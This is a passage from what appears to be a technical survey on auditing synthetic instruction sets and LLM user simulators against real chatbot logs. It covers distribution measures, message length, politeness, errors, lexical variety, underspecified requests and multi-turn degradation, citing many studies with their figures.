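Individual predictions can distinguish missed requests from invented ones, which the accuracy figure cannot. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend looking at the examples that the classifier labels with the most confidence. Among these, the correctly labeled real messages are the kind that the synthetic set lacks, and the correctly labeled synthetic ones are the kind that people seldom write.

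### Training on one set and predicting the other

The auditor can also train a language model on one set of instructions and measure how well it predicts the other. The measure is the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower values mean better prediction.

Zhao and colleagues used this method to test how much of other datasets WildChat covers. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the opening user messages of one dataset at a time and tested each resulting model on the opening messages of the others. The model trained on WildChat predicted ShareGPT and the volunteer-written Open Assistant prompts better than any model except those trained on these two datasets. It also came close to the best scores on the synthetic Alpaca and the expert-written Dolly.

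To interpret such scores, it helps to split them into two parts. If a model trained on synthetic instructions has learned the distribution $\hat{Q}$, its expected loss on real ones is

$$L_{Q \to P} = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat{Q})$$

The entropy $H(P)$ measures how inherently unpredictable the real instructions are, and only the second term measures the mismatch. Short, formulaic instructions are easy for any model to predict, so a low loss on Alpaca does not mean that the training set resembles Alpaca. Comparing models on the same test set avoids this problem, as does subtracting the loss of a model trained on the test set's own distribution, which is how Suh and Chang compute their transfer gap.

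The direction of the comparison also matters. Training a model on WildChat and testing it on Alpaca shows whether Alpaca contains requests unlike anything in real use. Finding what Alpaca misses requires training on Alpaca and testing on WildChat, because a model trained on a broad log can predict a narrow synthetic set very well even if that set covers only a small part of the log.

Pre-training weakens the method because the model has already been trained on so much text before the auditor fine-tunes it that it assigns few requests a low probability. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) observed this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* when they compared WildChat messages from different periods, regions and groups of users. The perplexity of these messages (the exponential of the negative log-likelihood) was close to that of random samples.

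Another measure, MAUVE, showed the same differences clearly. It uses a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It then groups the embeddings of both sets into clusters and combines the two directions of KL into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the sets match. Pairs of WildChat samples averaged 0.96 when drawn at random and 0.54 when drawn from different periods. An auditor who relied on perplexity alone could have concluded that WildChat users hardly changed over a year.

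### What real users score against each other

Every measure needs a baseline, which is the value it gives for two sets of real instructions. Splitting one log of real instructions at random gives the lowest baseline. The two parts differ only by chance, so a synthetic set that scores above this baseline when compared with the log differs from it in some way.

Whether that difference is large depends on how much real populations differ from one another, and they differ even within one service. In Seegmiller and Preum's comparison, WildChat users grouped by when they joined and how much they wrote had an average MAUVE score of 0.61. Users in different regions had a score of just 0.05, though a few heavy users in one region could account for part of that low score.

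Two floors are therefore worth reporting, one from a random split of the log and one from a second real population that the developer would accept as a substitute. A synthetic set that scores between the two differs measurably from the log, but by no more than ordinary variation among users. The auditor must calculate each floor with the same sample sizes, categories and cleaning rules as the main comparison, since all of these affect the score.

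### Mehri and colleagues' test of 24 simulated users

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, combined several of these tools to study user simulators, models that play the user's side of a conversation. They tested 22 general-purpose models told to act as users and two models trained for the role. The procedure has seven steps:

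1. **Collect real conversations.** They took 5,000 English WildChat conversations in which people wanted code and 5,000 in which people wanted a piece of writing.
2. **Extract goals.** For each conversation, GPT-4o had written a description of what the user was trying to achieve.
3. **Simulate.** Each simulator received a goal and pursued it with an assistant, Qwen3.5-122B. The instructions told it that users make typos, tend to be lazy and spread information over several messages, and warned it not to overdo this.
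4. **Describe the behaviour.** A model described the user in every real and simulated conversation on six facets: how they make requests, how they respond to the assistant, what background they give, their communication style, and the function of each message under two standard schemes for classifying dialogue (DAMSL and SGD). It had to leave out the topic, for example by writing "the target artifact" instead of naming a file type.
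5. **Embed.** They joined the six descriptions and turned them into a single embedding.
6. **Cluster.** They sorted the real and simulated embeddings together into 500 clusters, which play the part of the request types in the formulas above.
7. **Compare.** They calculated forward KL, backward KL and JS from the shares of real and simulated conversations in each cluster.

To set the floor, the researchers matched each real conversation with one from a different WildChat user who had a similar goal. The table gives JS for a selection of simulators. The "text" columns give the results when they skipped step 4 and embedded the users' messages directly.

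| User | Coding, behaviour | Coding, text | Writing, behaviour | Writing, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | Not reported | 0.020 | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.109 | 0.466 | 0.290 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.070 | 0.479 | 0.249 |
| gemma-4-31B | 0.297 | 0.091 | 0.545 | 0.313 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.071 | 0.613 | 0.335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.148 | 0.660 | 0.353 |
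| humanlm-opinion (trained) | 0.247 | 0.073 | 0.531 | 0.257 |
| UserLM-8b (trained) | 0.349 | 0.160 | 0.411 | 0.295 |

Even the best simulators differ from real users far more than real users differ from each other. GPT-5.4 scored 0.248 on coding, compared with 0.028 between real users, and 0.479 on writing, compared with 0.020. UserLM-8b came closest on writing, but it was trained on WildChat, possibly including the test conversations.

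Larger models were not reliably better. Llama-3.1-8B came closer to real users than Llama-3.3-70B on both tasks. In a small trial on writing, a version of Qwen3.5-4B without post-training also came closer than the post-trained version, scoring 0.557 against 0.609. This fits the idea that training a model to be an assistant makes it worse at imitating users, though one pair of models is not enough to establish it.

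The simulators also resembled one another, with JS below 0.10 in 30% of pairwise comparisons. Two synthetic sets can therefore match closely even when both are far from what real users ask.

Comparing raw text made the gap look small, especially on coding, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.070. Mehri and colleagues attribute this to overlap in vocabulary and subject matter. Each simulator was working on a real user's goal, so its messages covered much the same subject as that user's, and text embeddings depend heavily on subject. Comparing raw text also changed the ranking. On coding, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked level with GPT-5.4, although their behaviour scores were far apart, and UserLM-8b ranked last of all 24 simulators. The researchers report no floor for raw text, so it is impossible to judge how small 0.070 is.

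The clusters can show what kind of failure led to a score. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, clusters of mostly real users featured terse, businesslike messages and direct orders, while clusters of mostly simulated users featured thanks, greetings and enthusiasm.

### How far to trust these figures

Mehri and colleagues tested their clusters by showing 15 people sets of three behaviour descriptions, two from the same cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. This shows that the clusters group similar descriptions, but the participants never saw the conversations, so the test did not check whether the descriptions were accurate.

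The ranking of simulators hardly changed when the researchers used between 50 and 2,000 clusters, with correlations of at least 0.94. It was somewhat more sensitive to the embedding model, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97. Both checks concern only the order of the simulators, and the size of a JS value still depends on choices such as the number of clusters, because merging clusters can hide differences but never create them.

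A classifier can help estimate how much of the difference the clusters miss. Trained on the same behaviour embeddings, it distinguished GPT-5.4 from real coding users with 94.7% accuracy. By the formula above, the total variation is therefore at least 0.89, whereas a JS of 0.248 over the clusters is compatible with at most about 0.67. Across all simulators and both tasks, accuracy ranged from 90.9% to 99.6%, so the classifier detects the gap very well but is of little use for showing which simulators are worst.

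The scores for single facets show why each measure needs its own floor. On coding, GPT-5.4 scored 0.163 for how it makes requests and 0.417 for communication style, with floors of 0.039 and 0.028. Its score for dialogue functions under the SGD scheme looked worst, at 0.627, but the floor was also much higher, at 0.321. The real users' SGD embeddings had an average similarity of 0.993 to their nearest match, which suggests that the clustering produced much of this floor by separating almost identical descriptions.

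The published figures also have a scale problem. For any two distributions, JS is at most a quarter of the sum of forward and backward KL, an inequality that Nielsen credits to Lin. In the example with three types of request, the limit is 0.27 and JS is 0.125. For GPT-5.4 on coding, the published KL values of 0.261 and 0.265 give a limit of 0.13, but the published JS is 0.248. A single pair of distributions cannot produce all three numbers unless the researchers rescaled some of them. Mixed units do not explain the discrepancy, because converting JS from bits to nats would only reduce it to 0.17, still above the limit.

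Smoothing might explain it. Mehri and colleagues added a constant of 1/500 for each cluster to keep KL finite. If they added it to the shares rather than the counts, it would pull both distributions halfway towards uniform. Two sets with no cluster in common, each spread evenly over half the clusters, would then have a KL of only 0.55. In the results for communication style, KL does level off at around 0.6 while JS approaches its maximum. Whatever the cause, the figures are safe to compare only within a column, meaning between simulators on the same measure and task. The KL values are not comparable with the JS values or with KL values from another study.

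The real users also talked to different assistants (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) than the simulators did (Qwen3.5-122B). People respond to what an assistant does, so some of the gap may come from this difference. The floor does not include this effect, because it compares two groups of real users who had the same assistants.

### What changes when the simulator is given a goal

Most studies of user simulators also give the simulator a goal, often one taken from a real conversation. This keeps the topic roughly fixed, so simulated and real users differ mainly in manner, such as how they phrase the request, how much they reveal at a time and how they react to the answer. The design suits the study of manner, but it largely excludes differences in topic, which are a large part of the problem with synthetic instructions.

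Self-Instruct and Magpie don't give the model a real person's goal, so the model generates both the topic and the wording of each request, and either can be unrealistic. For example, Gemini Notebook generated nothing about the academic calendar for Kucia and Gawlik. A simulator given a student's goal of finding out when term ends could not have missed that topic, even if its phrasing was unnatural.

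Evidence from simulators with real goals is therefore relevant to wording and missing detail, but not to the mix of tasks or how often people make harmful requests. The evidence on wording applies only partly to synthetic instructions, because a simulator's prompt may ask for typos and short messages, as Mehri and colleagues' did, while a developer's prompt for generating instructions may ask for variety or difficulty. The extracted goal can also leave out background that the real user had, so that background will be missing from the simulator's messages.

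## Comparing how requests are worded

Most evidence on wording comes from studies of user simulators. These studies agree that models write more politely and formally than people do. Results on length and variety depend on which datasets an auditor compares and how the auditor averages them.

### Length

A model asked to play someone using a search assistant writes messages about three times as long as a person's. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) compared simulated messages with human ones from iKAT, a public test of conversational search systems. The simulated messages averaged 37.5 words and the human ones 12.8. About 5% of the human messages were very short, compared with none of the simulated ones. iKAT's organisers wrote the human messages to stand in for users, so these are not logged searches.

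The difference also appears in chat logs. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a user spent at least four turns on one task, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. The real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. The six simulators that worked from a prompt wrote between 309 and 2,102. The seventh, UserLM, was trained on WildChat and wrote 90.

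People who write requests on assignment are also wordier than real users. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) studied searches on a British car marketplace. Queries from six language models averaged 17.6 words, queries from recruited annotators 14.3, and live queries 4.8, with a median of 3. Queries of one or two words made up 47.3% of the live queries, 0.9% of the synthetic queries and 0.4% of the annotators' queries. Part of this gap comes from the task, since many live users typed only the name of a car, while the annotators mostly worked from descriptions with several requirements.

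Simulators are not always wordier than real users. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which compares simulated and human users of AI agents, both wrote similar numbers of words per turn. When whole datasets are compared, real users' messages can even be longer. The table uses Zhao and colleagues' figures for user message length in tokens. The last column is a rough estimate, explained below.

| Dataset | Who wrote the instructions | Mean | Standard deviation | Estimated median |
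|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A model | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 33 | 70 | 14 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chatbot users | 70 | 143 | 31 |
| ShareGPT | Chatbot users | 94 | 626 | 14 |
| Dolly | Experts | 110 | 261 | 43 |
| WildChat | Chatbot users | 296 | 1,609 | 53 |

WildChat messages are on average 15 times as long as Alpaca instructions. But the standard deviation of WildChat message lengths is more than five times the mean, and because lengths cannot be negative, this is possible only if a small share of messages is extremely long. Pasted text has this effect. If 95 users each type 20 words and five paste in a 3,000-word document, the mean is 169 words and the median is 20.

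The estimated medians assume that lengths follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for quantities with a long upper tail. For a mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the median of that curve is

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+(s/m)^2}}$$

Actual lengths may not fit the curve, so these values only illustrate how much the choice of average can matter. By this estimate, a typical WildChat message is about three times as long as a typical Alpaca instruction, and a typical ShareGPT message is slightly shorter than the Alpaca instruction.

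Reused templates also distort an average, because each copy adds the template's full length again. Zhao and colleagues found seven jailbreak prompts that users had copied from the internet, which appeared 9,845 times in total. 531 users sent one of them, "Do Anything Now", a total of 2,337 times. These copies are too few to change WildChat's mean much, but the automated templates that make up 39% of the later open release can distort even the median. If every templated prompt were longer than every ordinary message, the median of the whole log would fall at the 82nd percentile of the ordinary messages.

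An auditor needs the full distribution of message lengths, with templates counted separately, and should report at least the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the share of messages under about five words. It also helps to measure requests separately from any material pasted in with them, because a synthetic set can have requests that are too long and pasted material that is too short, and the two errors can cancel out in the mean message length.

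### Register

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored register, or how formal or casual a message is, as part of a measure of "user-likeness". They hid the last user message in each of 1,000 English WildChat conversations and had GPT-5 reconstruct it from the earlier messages. GPT-5 Mini then scored the real and reconstructed messages from 1 to 5 on brevity, informality and information pacing. A message scores high on information pacing when it gives only the immediate need and leaves details for later.

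Across the 998 usable pairs, the real messages averaged 4.07 and the reconstructions averaged 2.94. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs, tied in 24.9% and scored lower in 11.8%. The gap was 0.91 points for brevity, 0.90 for informality and 1.56 for information pacing.

The scale gives short, casual messages higher scores by design, so it measures closeness to that style rather than realism in general. In a separate check, 30 people rated 200 generated requests on the same scales. Their average ratings correlated well with the model's on brevity (0.80) and information pacing (0.75) but only moderately on informality (0.44), so the informality gap is the least certain of the three.

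The wording of requests can also be compared by grammar, which doesn't require a judge. Ventirozos and colleagues found that function words such as "the", "with" and "under" make up 20.8% of the words in live car searches and 42.3% of those in queries written by annotators, so even people write in fuller sentences when a researcher asks them for a query.

People also word messages differently depending on whom they think they are addressing. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that users' messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness and formality and 5.3% higher on grammatical fluency than messages to AI assistants. A model that imitates how people write to each other may therefore write more formally than real chatbot users do.

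The way users word requests also changes over time. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, annotated 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025, all from ShareChat. The later prompts had fewer politeness markers and more fragments. The largest change was a drop of 14.9 percentage points in the share of prompts that explicitly stated the requested action. A synthetic set that matched a 2023 log would therefore be somewhat too formal for 2025. However, the two samples may contain different users and tasks, so individual people may not have changed their style.

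### Politeness

Simulated users in *Lost in Simulation* used words like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for human users. They also asked questions in 18.8% of turns, compared with 9.8% for humans. In AutoSim, the default simulator was polite in 21% of messages and the human writers in 12%. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports more hedging and face-saving from simulated users, while real users were more direct and emotional, especially about failed deliveries and poor service.

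Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, combined politeness with verbosity and other features into a score for communication style. They recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators on the same tasks. For each feature, with value *M* for the simulator and *H* for the people, the score is

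$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

The style score is the average over features. Different groups of people scored 87.4 when compared with one another. The best simulator in the main results scored 60.8 and the worst 22.1.

The politeness rates in *Lost in Simulation*, 39.2% and 19.9%, give a score of 67. But if people send very short messages 5% of the time and a simulator never does, that feature scores 0, and it would also score 0 if people sent them 90% of the time. A low average can therefore come from missing a few rare habits or from getting common ones badly wrong, and an auditor needs the separate rates to distinguish the two.

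### Errors

A simulator can make as many typing mistakes as real users without writing realistic messages overall. Using an automatic grammar checker, Liu and colleagues found an error rate of 9.17 for real users and between 1.98 and 2.95 for simulators based on GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3. GPT-5.2 reached 9.91 when told simply to act as a human user, but it wrote more than four times as many words per conversation as real users did.

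A grammar checker's total also combines different kinds of mistake, such as dropped apostrophes, missing full stops and a second-language speaker's word order, and may count them all equally. A simulator can therefore match real users' total with errors that they rarely make.

Missing punctuation can also affect measures of reading difficulty. Real users' messages had a Flesch–Kincaid score of 11.36, which nominally means that a reader needs about 11 years of schooling, while most of the prompted simulators scored between 6 and 10. The score rises with the number of words per sentence, and a message without full stops counts as one long sentence. This may explain why hurried messages appear harder to read than a model's careful prose.

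### Variety

Researchers often use MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, to test whether people use a wider range of words than a single model does. MTLD is the average number of consecutive words it takes for repetition to push the share of different words below a fixed threshold, so higher scores mean less repetition. It is less sensitive to text length than a simple count of different words.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, calculated MTLD for 10,000 samples from each of 15 datasets. One was their own SynthQuestions, which contains a million instructions. To create each instruction, they had a model read a web document, describe a hypothetical user with a reason to ask something, and write that user's request.

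| Human set | MTLD | Synthetic set | MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 86.58 | SynthQuestions | 77.19 |
| InstructionWild | 80.18 | UltraChat | 73.90 |
| Dolly | 76.62 | SocraticChat | 65.67 |
| Open Assistant | 69.64 | Alpaca | 64.08 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 59.94 | Evol-Instruct | 60.19 |
| ShareGPT | 59.86 | OpenHermes | 60.10 |
| Chatbot Arena | 58.44 | GenQA | 58.75 |
| | | MAmmoTH2 | 53.00 |

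The human datasets average 70 on MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, and the synthetic ones average 64, but the two groups' scores overlap almost completely. Alpaca, a synthetic dataset grown from 175 seed tasks, scores higher than LMSYS-Chat-1M, a human one. The difference between the human datasets WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M is larger than the range of the synthetic scores, so a single MTLD score is weak evidence of whether people or a model wrote a dataset.

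The diversity scores may also include the assistants' responses. Zhu and colleagues list 74 tokens per turn for Alpaca, close to the combined length of instruction and response in Zhao and colleagues' figures. If the scores cover the same text as the token counts, models wrote much of the scored text even in the chat logs, which would make the two groups look more alike.

When Liu and colleagues measured user messages alone, the prompted simulators had a more diverse vocabulary than real users, with MTLD scores of 112 to 153 against 59. UserLM's was much less diverse, at 21.4. A model can score high because it tends to avoid repetition and use elaborate words. One SynthQuestions sample is a 51-word question about thyroid tests, full of technical terms that hardly repeat, which few people would type.

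Adding variety can make a set of synthetic queries less realistic. When Ventirozos and colleagues gave the models personality traits to express, the queries were longer and less like live traffic than those from a plain prompt. Telling the models to write fragments and bare noun phrases made the queries more varied and more like live traffic, but it also led the models to drop words such as "under" and "within", which sometimes removed a condition the query was supposed to contain.

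### How much a better prompt can fix

One remedy is to tell the model to write like a user. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to separate simulated search messages from human ones. With the default prompt, the classifier's AUC was 0.88. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

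They then tried several ways of improving the prompt:

- An automated loop revised the prompt repeatedly, using the differences between simulated and human messages. The average length fell from 37.5 words to 11.0, but politeness rose from 21% to 39%, and there were still no very short messages. The AUC was about 0.85.
- A one-line instruction to write about 12 words and skip pleasantries matched the summary statistics better than the loop did, but left the AUC above 0.9.
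- Showing the model real short messages as examples brought the average length to 12.3 words. The AUC was 0.94, the same as for the default prompt under a stronger classifier.

No prompt brought the AUC below 0.84. One reason is that shortening a message does not make it resemble a real query. The simulator told to be brief dropped useful words along with the padding. Its messages had an overlap of 0.19 with a fully spelled-out version of what the user needed to know, compared with 0.23 for the default simulator and 0.56 for human messages.

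This affected the simulator's results. On one set of difficult searches, human queries averaged 0.016 on a 0-to-1 measure of search quality. The default simulator's queries scored 0.136 higher and the brief ones 0.087 higher. A developer who tested with either would have overestimated how well the search system worked for people.

Training had a much larger effect than prompting. After Zerhoudi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on human messages, the AUC fell to 0.45, about what guessing would give, and the excess in search quality fell to 0.014, too small to distinguish from zero. Three people each tried to pick out the simulated user, and they succeeded in 28 to 30 of 30 trials with the default version but only 4 to 11 with the trained one. Guessing would give about 15, and a score as low as 4 is very unlikely by chance, so at least one of them probably noticed a difference but mistook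 the simulated user for the real one.

The AUC figures come from 82 held-out search turns and one style of human writing, so 0.85 is not a general limit on prompting. They do show that a classifier can easily separate the two sets even when length and politeness look realistic.

### Evidence for an internal assistant bias

Jeong and colleagues investigated why prompting a model to act as a user works poorly. Earlier researchers had suggested that training a model to be a helpful assistant leaves it with an assistant bias, a tendency to be cooperative and pursue the task even when playing someone else. Jeong and colleagues looked for this bias in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text.

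They selected 720 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, balanced across 24 types. For each one, the model wrote one reflection from the user's point of view and another from the assistant's. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so subtracting one set of activations from the other removes much of what depends on the topic. The average difference over the conversations *D* is the user role vector:

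$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\big(h(d,\text{user}) - h(d,\text{assistant})\big)$$

Here *h* is the activation at one layer for the first token of the reflection. Adding a multiple of **v** to the activations while the model writes steers it towards the user role, and subtracting a multiple steers it towards the assistant role.

Steering had a large effect on style. Qwen 3.5 9B wrote requests for 100 invented goals without being told to act as a user. Its unsteered requests scored 1.51 for user-likeness. Steering towards the user role raised the score to 3.76, and steering towards the assistant role lowered it to 1.05. For a goal about flat-pack furniture, steering towards the user role produced two short sentences, while steering towards the assistant role produced a paragraph of detailed steps. The short version was still polite and included "Could you please guide me through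 the process?"

The vector also pointed away, though only modestly, from most of the 20 assistant-like traits tested, including "accommodating" and "cooperative". In longer simulations, activation along the user direction weakened as the conversation went on, which fits the idea that a simulator drifts back towards its usual role.

This is good evidence that models represent the two roles differently and that the difference affects wording. It does not show that assistant training created the bias, which would require comparing the same model before and after that training. Steering is also a crude correction. Stronger steering made the requests copy more of the goal's text. In simulated maths tutoring, steering raised the share of student messages expressing doubt from 39.4% to 57.2%, further from the real figure of 33.7%.

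### Prompts that look real one at a time

Some synthetic prompts pass for human ones. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, gave three people 120 sets of three prompts and asked them to rank the prompts in each set by how likely a real person would be to type them, with ties allowed. Each set contained one prompt from a chat log, one written by Claude Opus 4.8 and one made by inserting a topic into a template, all matched in topic, purpose and political stance. A lower rank means more realistic.

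| Prompt | Mean rank | Share of first places |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.25 | 39.2% |
| Written by Claude | 1.26 | 36.1% |
| Templated | 1.53 | 24.7% |

Claude had detailed instructions and 20 real prompts as examples for each topic, far more help than most simulators get. The result suggests that a capable model given this much help can write single prompts that people find as believable as real ones. Templates did worse even though Chalkidis took many of them from chat logs, so borrowing real phrasing does not guarantee a realistic prompt.

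The study is small and covers six political topics. The three people agreed only weakly with one another (0.21 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement), which would make any small difference between real and synthetic prompts harder to detect. Their guidelines listed casual language, typos and missing detail as signs of a human author, and a model can imitate those signs without using them as often as people do.

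A reader cannot tell from a single prompt how often a feature occurs. Many real users say "please", so a polite message is not suspicious in itself. At the politeness rates reported in *Lost in Simulation*, someone judging single turns by politeness alone would be right at most about 60% of the time. In 100 independent turns from one source, we would expect about 39 polite turns from simulated users and 20 from people, so counting them would identify the source about 98% of the time.

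Missing kinds of messages are even harder to notice. A person might have written any one of AutoSim's messages, so checking them individually wouldn't reveal that the set has no very short ones. If 5% of human messages are very short, a random sample of 80 would have less than a 2% chance of containing none. Liu and colleagues make the same criticism of studies that ask judges to rate conversations one by one.

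Chalkidis's result is compatible with the large gaps in the other studies because it concerns how believable single prompts are to people, and a classifier trained on many examples can pick up patterns that people miss. The study reports no such test, so it is unclear whether Claude's prompts would also pass as real when judged as a collection.

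## Comparing how much users leave unsaid

A message can be short and casual and still contain everything an assistant needs, so realistic wording does not guarantee realistic gaps in information. An auditor has to measure those gaps separately, and requests can be incomplete in different ways:

- An ambiguous request has more than one reading. The answer to "What day of the week was 03/04/2025?" is Thursday if the date means 3 April and Tuesday if it means 4 March.
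- An underspecified request can have one clear reading and still lack a detail that the answer depends on. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) uses the example "What is the weather?", which names no place.
- Some requests become complete only over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split a school maths problem this way. The user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. An assistant that answers before hearing about the melting will say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

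Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, define underspecification in a way that covers all of these. A request *Q* is underspecified whenever Pr(Θ | *Q*), the probability of the user's goal Θ given that request, leaves more than one goal possible. Almost every request meets that definition, so they also grade severity. A gap is critical if a good answer is difficult without the missing facts, and minor if a good answer is still possible. One of their examples of a critical gap is "A friend of mine barely talks to me anymore and I don't know why."

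### How often real requests lack something

In the InstructGPT data, labelers marked roughly 5% to 8% of prompts as ambiguous, depending on the part of the dataset. Ouyang and colleagues used one label for the whole prompt, so the figure does not separate prompts with two readings from prompts with missing details. It probably understates how often information is missing, because labelers could skip very unclear prompts. A labeler can also find a prompt clear even though it lacks facts that would change the best answer.

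Herlihy and colleagues found a much higher rate when they looked for missing facts. They had a model label 600 English prompts from Open Assistant, and more than 23% had critical gaps. Laban and colleagues, citing this work, say that minor gaps are about as common as severe ones, which would mean that nearly half the prompts lacked something. But volunteers wrote these prompts for a public dataset, and many of them had experience with prompting. Herlihy and colleagues expect novices to leave out more.

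More recent evidence comes from people using a research agent for their own work. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and DR Tulu, an agent that searches the literature and writes reports with citations. They selected conversations in which the researcher rewrote the query after seeing an answer, then compared the first version with the last. In 176 of 203 cases (87%), the last version contained information that the first had lacked. Of those 176 first versions:

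- 45% lacked limits on scope, such as a period, place or population.
- 37% lacked a precise technical term.
- 33% lacked preferences about the answer, such as criteria for a comparison.

Wen and colleagues looked only at queries that someone had chosen to rewrite, so the 87% is not a rate for queries in general. The kinds of gap are more informative than that figure. People sometimes leave out a technical term because they don't know it yet, whereas a model writing a question about the subject can usually use the correct term.

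Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three research benchmarks. For example, "COX-2 inhibitors" became "enzyme inhibitors". They gave both versions to three research agents and scored every answer against the original question. Answers to the vaguer versions met the original need less well, but their citations were about as accurate. The agents often answered without asking for the missing information, even when they detected that something was missing. A user may therefore get a well-sourced answer to a slightly different question without noticing.

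### Failures users never point out

Complaints are a poor guide to what users leave unsaid. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* used Claude Opus 4.6 to assess 100,000 WildChat conversations. The model identified a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. One of the most common patterns was the "silent mismatch", in which the assistant pursues a different goal from the user's but its response is plausible enough that neither notices.

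The 79% is partly due to short conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message and so had no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, users still did not point out 50% of failures, so an auditor who searched a log for corrections and complaints would miss many of the requests that an assistant misunderstood.

Newer assistants probably handle missing detail better, but they still often guess. When the researchers gave 2,000 single-message WildChat prompts to newer models, the overall failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original responses to under 10%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of responses labelled as answering without clarifying fell from 39.5% to 21.7%, and the share labelled as making a silent assumption fell from 15.8% to 10.0%. These shares are uncertain because the labelling models agreed only weakly on both labels (0.21 and 0.20, where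 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

### When the details arrive in pieces

Laban and colleagues measured what happens when a user supplies the details gradually. They took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks, covering coding, database queries, tool use, maths, table captions and summaries. They used GPT-4o to split each instruction into pieces, then checked the results. GPT-4o mini simulated the user, revealing at most one piece per message to each of 15 assistants.

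On average, the assistants scored 39% lower than when they received the complete instruction at once. Laban and colleagues summarise this as a fall from about 90% to 65%, but in their detailed results, the averages across all 15 models are 84% and 49% on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

The rewording that came with splitting explains little of the loss, since the assistants kept 95.1% of their original score when they received all the pieces together as a list. The assistants mainly became less reliable. Laban and colleagues scored ten conversations per instruction and found that the 90th percentile fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The assistants often guessed at missing details, proposed a full answer too early and then relied on it after new information had arrived. Repeating all the details in a final message raised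 GPT-4o's score on those four tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it reached with complete instructions.

Laban and colleagues acknowledge that these conversations are not a sample of how people behave. The experiment therefore shows how assistants cope with details that arrive late, but not how often users supply them that way. Most users would probably reveal information faster than one detail at a time, although reliability fell sharply even in a smaller test on 31 instructions where the information came in only two messages. The simulated users were also more helpful than real ones in that they always had all the necessary information and never wandered off the task.

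Newer models have the same weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models, scoring them from 0 to 1:

| Model | Loss when details arrived in pieces |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.137 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.164 |
| GPT-4o | 0.193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.224 |

GPT-4o was tested in both studies, and its average loss over the six tasks in Laban and colleagues' study was about 0.28. Differences in set-up can therefore change the loss considerably, so comparing models within one study is safer. In this study, GPT-5.6 Luna loses less than GPT-4o, but its loss is still substantial.

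Li and colleagues also tested whether the assistants' earlier answers were misleading them. They replayed each conversation with every earlier response replaced by the word "Acknowledged". This raised the average score by only 0.027, but scores rose by 0.223 on tool use and fell by 0.133 on coding, where earlier responses may contain work that later responses depend on.

The problem also remains when the assistant can search for documents. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a loss with every search method tested, partly because a question split into pieces retrieves different documents. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to models misunderstanding what users mean rather than lacking ability, and found that having another model turn the user's messages into explicit instructions reduced the loss.

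### A model trained to write the user's side

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built UserLM to imitate how real users reveal what they want. They removed near-duplicates from WildChat's English conversations and trained the model on the user turns of 343,951 of those that remained. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short description of the user's goal without the specific details. UserLM learned to write the opening message from that goal, to write later messages from the goal and the conversation so far, and to stop when the real user had stopped.

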